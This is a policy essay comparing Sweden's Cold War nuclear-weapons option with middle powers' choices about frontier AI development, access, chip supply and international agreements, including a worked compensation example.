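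Open models also have weaknesses that matter for defence and that the average lag does not show. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a finding from October 2026 that open models trail by six to seven months in cyber capabilities. In July, British and American government testers tried Kimi K3 on 41 tasks that involved attacking known software flaws. It never gained the ability to run any code it chose, the most serious outcome, while the best closed models did in about 20 tasks. Woodward and Rogoyski, who describe the test, point out that the closed models ran without their usual safeguards, so an ordinary customer would have got less from them.

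The supply of open models could also end. Chinese companies now make many of the best ones, and in July 2026 there were reports that Washington was considering restrictions on them. Woodward and Rogoyski advise states to keep lawfully obtained weights and the computers to run them. This resembles the Swedish commanders' 1965 plan to store heavy water, except that the weights, unlike heavy water, would be outdated ten years later.

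### Access in place of protection

Swedish officers came to see American protection as an alternative to a national bomb, although nobody had promised them that protection. For a state without a frontier AI developer, the comparable alternative to building its own model is access to somebody else's.

OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) shows how limited that access can be. On 1 September, OpenAI announced that its new model Astra had reached its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI planned to release Astra widely, but with safeguards that would block much of this work. Only a small group of testers would get the advanced cyber capabilities at first, and other defenders would get them later through the Daybreak Blue programme. Axios' *OpenAI to limit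 access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reported the same limits.

OpenAI justified the limits on safety grounds, did not mention nationality, and applied them to most American customers too. But a foreign government that wanted to use Astra to find flaws in its power grid could not assume that OpenAI, a private company, would choose it as a tester.

The delay matters because attackers don't need permission to use open models. If those models are six to seven months behind in cyber capabilities, a government admitted after two months has four or five months to repair its systems before attackers can download a comparable model, while one admitted after eight months has no head start.

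The United States had already shown in June that access could stop altogether. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic, another leading American developer, to obtain a licence before providing its Mythos and Fable models to any foreign person. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) explains that this included Anthropic's foreign employees. The company disabled Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for all customers because it could not quickly separate users by nationality, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. The department ended the order on 30 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Commerce Department terminated export controls suspending Anthropic's Claude Fable 5*. International users got the more widely used model back the next day, after nineteen days without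 it.

The interruption lasted only nineteen days, and Washington may have learned from it to use a narrower measure next time. American developers also earn a growing share of their revenue from foreign customers, which is a strong reason to keep serving them. Still, the order initially made no exception for allies, and the French president warned that Europe could not build on models that someone might switch off overnight.

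Uncertain access to frontier AI is also worth less than uncertain military protection. The mere possibility of American help could deter an attack on Sweden, but a hospital or bank that relies on a model needs it every day and gets no similar benefit from the possibility of access.

States have paid a lot to escape this kind of doubt. Woodward and Rogoyski write that Europe built its Galileo satellite navigation system largely because the United States could cut off access to GPS, even though most of the countries involved were American allies.

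Chatham House's *How middle powers can weather US and Chinese AI dominance* (2026) recommends national AI strategies for such states. It also discusses the option of committing fully to one superpower's technology in return for guaranteed access. A Forethought essay argues that middle powers should be prepared to turn to China if the United States does not give them enough access for their security. That threat would be credible from a country whose chips or support Washington needs, but much less so from Sweden or Switzerland acting alone. The Foundation for American Innovation considers it an open question which contracts and institutions could guarantee long-term access.

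### Chips in place of uranium

In the 1960s, the United States supplied cheap uranium on the condition that buyers accept inspection and not use it for weapons. These terms ended the Swedish military's share in a civilian reactor. Suppliers of advanced chips could constrain buyers in a similar way today.

The Biden administration tried something like this in January 2025. Its Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion gave eighteen close allies preferential access to American AI chips and limited the computing power that most other countries could import. The eighteen included Sweden but not Switzerland. The Trump administration withdrew the framework in May 2025, before its main rules took effect. The United Arab Emirates later accepted American export conditions and limits on its cooperation with China to secure a large AI campus.

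Researchers have proposed tying supply to restraint. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests a "Secure Chips Agreement" that would restrict advanced chips for states that did not take part. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (2025) reviews proposals to share the benefits of AI with states that join an agreement, or to restrict trade in AI products with those that do not meet its standards.

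Conditions on chips could be much more effective than conditions on uranium. Sweden could have fuelled a separate military reactor with its own, more expensive uranium. A small state has no comparable way to make frontier chips, since even the United States and China depend on foreign suppliers for parts of the process.

Delivered chips give the buyer some protection, because they keep working for years even if the supplier refuses to sell more. A foreign company that hosts a model can cut off access to it within a day. A state worried about sudden pressure should therefore prefer chips in its own data centres, even if it only runs other developers' models on them.

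An agreement of this kind would differ from the Swedish case by stating explicitly what members received for their restraint. A state that had always bought chips freely could still reasonably see the new condition as a threat.

### Where the nuclear comparison breaks down

The most important difference is that civilian and military uses are much harder to separate in AI than in nuclear technology. Inspectors can often recognise a reactor making weapons plutonium by its frequent fuel changes. But an AI model that can repair a bank's software can also find flaws that a thief could exploit. OpenAI tries to separate these uses after training, partly by teaching the model to refuse. In its tests, Astra refused 91.5 per cent of attempts to trick it into disallowed cyber work, compared with 59 per cent for an earlier model. These safeguards limit what users can do, but the developer still has a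 model capable of both uses.

The civilian benefits of frontier AI are also potentially much larger. Sweden could give up weapons plutonium and keep nuclear electricity, but a state that gives up frontier training could lose an industry, and perhaps influence over the systems that its schools, courts and companies use. It has to count these losses as well as any loss to its defence.

A second problem is that any fixed limit on computing weakens as better methods reduce the amount needed to reach a given capability. The 2025 American framework applied to certain closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. If methods keep improving at the same rate, a developer could produce an equally capable model two years later with an eighth of that amount, well below the limit. Finke assumes an agreement that caps computing power, and accepts that models would keep improving under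 it. Members would have to keep lowering the cap or let the promise weaken.

It is also unclear what line a state would be promising not to cross. A nuclear explosion is unmistakable, but the AI frontier is set by the most capable models at the time. A state's model can fall behind the frontier without changing, because a company elsewhere releases a better one. OpenAI's Critical threshold is more definite, but the company wrote it for its own products and decides when a model has reached it.

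How to verify limits on AI is also unsettled. Inspectors can weigh plutonium, but computing is harder to account for because the same processors can train a model or serve ordinary customers. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) examines processors that could enforce agreed limits themselves, and warns that an agreement relying only on verification could be unstable if members believed a rival might suddenly abandon it.

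Other countries would also have less time to react. If Sweden had left the Non-Proliferation Treaty, they would have had years before it could produce a weapon. Finke recommends four months' notice for an AI agreement, mainly because the fastest construction of a frontier data centre took about that long. A newcomer without experienced researchers would need longer. But a state that had kept a strong team and a large data centre might need much less time, and its promise would be harder to rely on.

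### How much states might ask

Many states might give up the right to develop frontier AI in exchange for very little, because they could not use it. Woodward and Rogoyski consider frontier training out of reach for states that start with little or no capability. Marcel Salathé, who helps lead an AI centre at the Swiss technical university in Lausanne, told Swissinfo that control over the whole supply chain was "completely impossible for a small country like Switzerland". If a state would not create its own frontier AI developer even after losing access to foreign models, the option to do so has no value. Such a state might gain from an agreement that made the leading developers safer.

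But a promise may change nothing if a state gives up nothing by making it. If a hundred states that could never train a frontier model agree not to do so, the same companies will continue to train them. An agreement needs the states that could develop frontier AI and still want to, and these will probably ask for the most in return. They resemble Sweden in 1958, when it was still considering nuclear weapons, more than Sweden in 1968, when it had decided against them. As training costs fall, more states could also become able to train models above a fixed threshold. That is a reason to seek promises early, while states give up little by making them, although a government that later regretted its promise might leave the agreement.

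Forgoing frontier AI could be a large sacrifice, because the technology may become as basic to an economy as electricity. A state would be reluctant to rely on foreigners for its growth and cyber defence, and Galileo shows that even allies will spend billions to avoid such dependence. An agreement might also restrict more than national laboratories. Computer Weekly's *Sweden gets help pulling its sovereign AI socks up* reports a €10 billion investment in a Swedish AI data centre. If an agreement stopped foreign companies from training large models there, Sweden could lose business even though it had no frontier developer of its own.

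Most of the economic benefit, however, comes from using AI, and a state that promises not to train frontier models is still free to use them. The Foundation for American Innovation argues that middle powers can still compete, and even lead, in adopting AI across their governments and economies. On this view, a state should ask little in return for giving up development, as long as it can count on access. After the events of June 2026, that is a lot to assume. What a state asks for in return may therefore depend less on what a national developer would cost than on how far its government trusts foreign suppliers.

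### An example of compensation

We can also apply the formula used above to value Sweden's option to build a bomb, if we replace "wanting the weapons" with "losing access to foreign frontier models". It shows how strongly a state's loss from forgoing frontier AI depends on that access.

A hypothetical state is planning for the next ten years. A long cut-off would cost it €60 billion, even after open models replaced everything they could. If it has kept the option to build, it can respond by creating its own developer for €35 billion, the think tank's upper estimate, and other countries' reactions would cost it another €5 billion. Building would therefore cost €40 billion in total and avoid the €60 billion loss. Keeping the option costs €1 billion over the ten years. The €60 billion and the €5 billion are invented, and it is generous to assume that the new developer would replace the lost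 access immediately.

If the chance of a cut-off is 25 per cent, a state that has kept the option to build can expect to pay €1 billion for the option plus a quarter of €40 billion, or €11 billion. If it has promised not to build, it can expect to lose a quarter of €60 billion, or €15 billion. The state should therefore ask for the difference, €4 billion, before it signs. The table repeats the calculation for other risks.

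| Chance of a cut-off if the state keeps the option | Chance if it signs | Compensation to demand (€ billion) |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 4 |
| 10% | 10% | 1 |
| 5% | 5% | 0 |
| 10% | 25% | 10 |
| 25% | 5% | −8 |

In the first three rows, signing has no effect on access. In the rows after that, the price falls steadily as access becomes more reliable, and at 5 per cent the state can give up the option for nothing.

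In the fourth row, the supplier treats the state worse once the promise has removed the state's only alternative, which was to build for itself. This raises the price from €1 billion to €10 billion, so a government that ignored the effect would sell its option for far too little.

In the last row, the agreement includes dependable access, and the state gains enough security that it should be willing to pay up to €8 billion to join. A leading country could therefore obtain restraint without paying for it, if others believed its guarantee of access. After June 2026, a guarantee that one official could suspend by letter would probably not be enough. Chips already installed in the state's own data centres, together with a stored copy of a recent model, would be more convincing.

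Open models affect the result as much as the guarantee does. If they improved enough to reduce the loss from a cut-off to €40 billion, the state would gain nothing by building, so the right to build would be worthless. The right would also be worthless to a small state that stood to lose €20 billion, and only changes in access would matter to it. Each percentage point that an agreement added to the risk of a cut-off would raise that state's expected loss by €200 million.

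### What a national study should estimate

*Buy versus Build an LLM* (2026) gives governments a framework for choosing between a national language model and a foreign one, with criteria that include security, cost and dependence on suppliers. A government considering a promise never to build its own model would need more than this framework, and the Swedish and Swiss studies suggest where its gaps are likely to be.

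| What to estimate | What went wrong in Sweden or Switzerland |
|---|---|
| What the promise would forbid: training, hosting or use | Officials argued for years about where protection research ended |
| Cost of entry and of staying at the frontier, with likely overruns | Early plans left out aircraft, and the Mirage cost far more than parliament had approved |
| Yearly cost of staff, computers and stored models, and who pays | The military relied on a civilian reactor that then changed its fuel |
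| Losses if foreign access stopped | The device group never put a value on its weapons |
| Chance of losing access, with and without the promise | Swedish officers relied on American help that nobody had promised |
| Harm from other states' reactions | Planners mentioned the risk but did not price it |

Some of these figures are easier to get than their equivalents were in the 1960s. Nobody could test a small nuclear arsenal against a Soviet invasion, but a government can ask a hospital, a tax office and a cyber defence team to use only open models for two weeks and measure what they lose. It can also ask companies what the nineteen-day interruption in June 2026 cost them.

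The estimate of how long a state would need to enter frontier AI would need frequent revision. Open models are only months behind the leaders and training costs are changing quickly, so the estimate could be badly wrong within a year. The study should therefore state the assumptions behind each figure, so that officials can update the figures without starting again.

Who writes the estimates also matters, as the Swedish ones showed. AI companies hoping for public contracts would have reasons to understate the cost of a national developer, and foreign suppliers would have reasons to claim it was bound to fail. Switzerland already has an interdepartmental working group on digital sovereignty, which the Swiss government has asked to coordinate measures and propose new ones. The group could commission estimates from people with no stake in the result.

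Forbidding such a study, as Sweden did in 1960, would be a mistake even for a government that never intended to build frontier AI. Without an estimate of what it would lose if its access were cut off, the government could not tell whether an offer of chips, money or guaranteed access was worth accepting.
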